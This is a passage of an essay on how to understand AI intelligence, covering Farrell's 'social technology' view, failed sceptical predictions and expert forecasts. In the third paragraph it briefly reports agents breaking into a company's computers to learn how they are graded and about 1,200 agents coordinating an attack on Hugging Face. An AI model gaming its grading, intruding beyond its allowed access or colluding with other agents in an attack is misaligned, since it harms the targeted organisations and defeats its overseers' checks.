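The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks both sides ask too narrow a question. In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, he develops an idea he shares with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. They compare language models to markets and bureaucracies, which turn more information than any person could process into something people can use, such as a price or an official category. A language model does something similar with the texts people have written.

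Farrell wants social scientists to ask the kind of questions about AI that people ask about the housing market. People ask who gains from the market and who can't afford a home, not whether the market is cleverer than an estate agent. Farrell quotes Shalizi's suggestion that the Industrial Revolution was the "Singularity", the moment when technology transforms life beyond prediction.

This comparison works better for a chatbot that summarises other people's writing than for an agent that works towards a goal for days. Such an agent may break into a company's computers to find out how it is being graded, and markets do nothing similar. But the approach may still be useful for understanding agents. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 agents coordinated the Hugging Face attack through a message board they had improvised. Testing one model's intelligence would not have revealed how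 a large group of them would organise itself.

### Which predictions have failed

Several sceptical predictions have done badly. When Kelly asked AI experts in 2017 for evidence that machine intelligence was growing exponentially, they said they had no measure of it and that progress didn't work that way. METR now has a measure that has grown exponentially for years, although it covers a limited range of tasks. In 2024 Chollet argued that language models mostly retrieved patterns from their training and so couldn't adapt to new puzzles. That December OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent on the first ARC test. Chollet accepted this as a real advance, but thought o3 was searching for solutions, not just retrieving them. In 2026 the gap in action efficiency closed as well.

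The forecasters have also been wrong. I. J. Good thought that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted one within thirty years. *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would score 85 per cent on a test of software repairs by the middle of 2025, but the best scores that summer were about 75 per cent. Its most important date, March 2027, has not arrived yet.

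Experts still disagree widely about how AI will develop. In a small METR study in August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in the computing power and algorithms behind AI would become three times faster by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast concerns a different event from the study's, which makes the disagreement hard to measure.

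In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task was 2047, but for a 50% chance that they could do every occupation it was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled idea of what they were forecasting. This supports Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' complaint about definitions more directly than any argument about *g* does.

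If *AI 2027* is right about its dates, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about how fast AI can change the world. Kelly could still be right that intelligence has many dimensions, since a machine might surpass people in all of them. Farrell's questions about who gains and who loses would become more urgent, as would Cave's history of people who thought superior intelligence entitled them to rule. By Aristotle's reasoning, a machine that reasoned better than everyone would have a right to govern us. Most people would reject that conclusion, and they can do so without denying that the machine is more intelligent.
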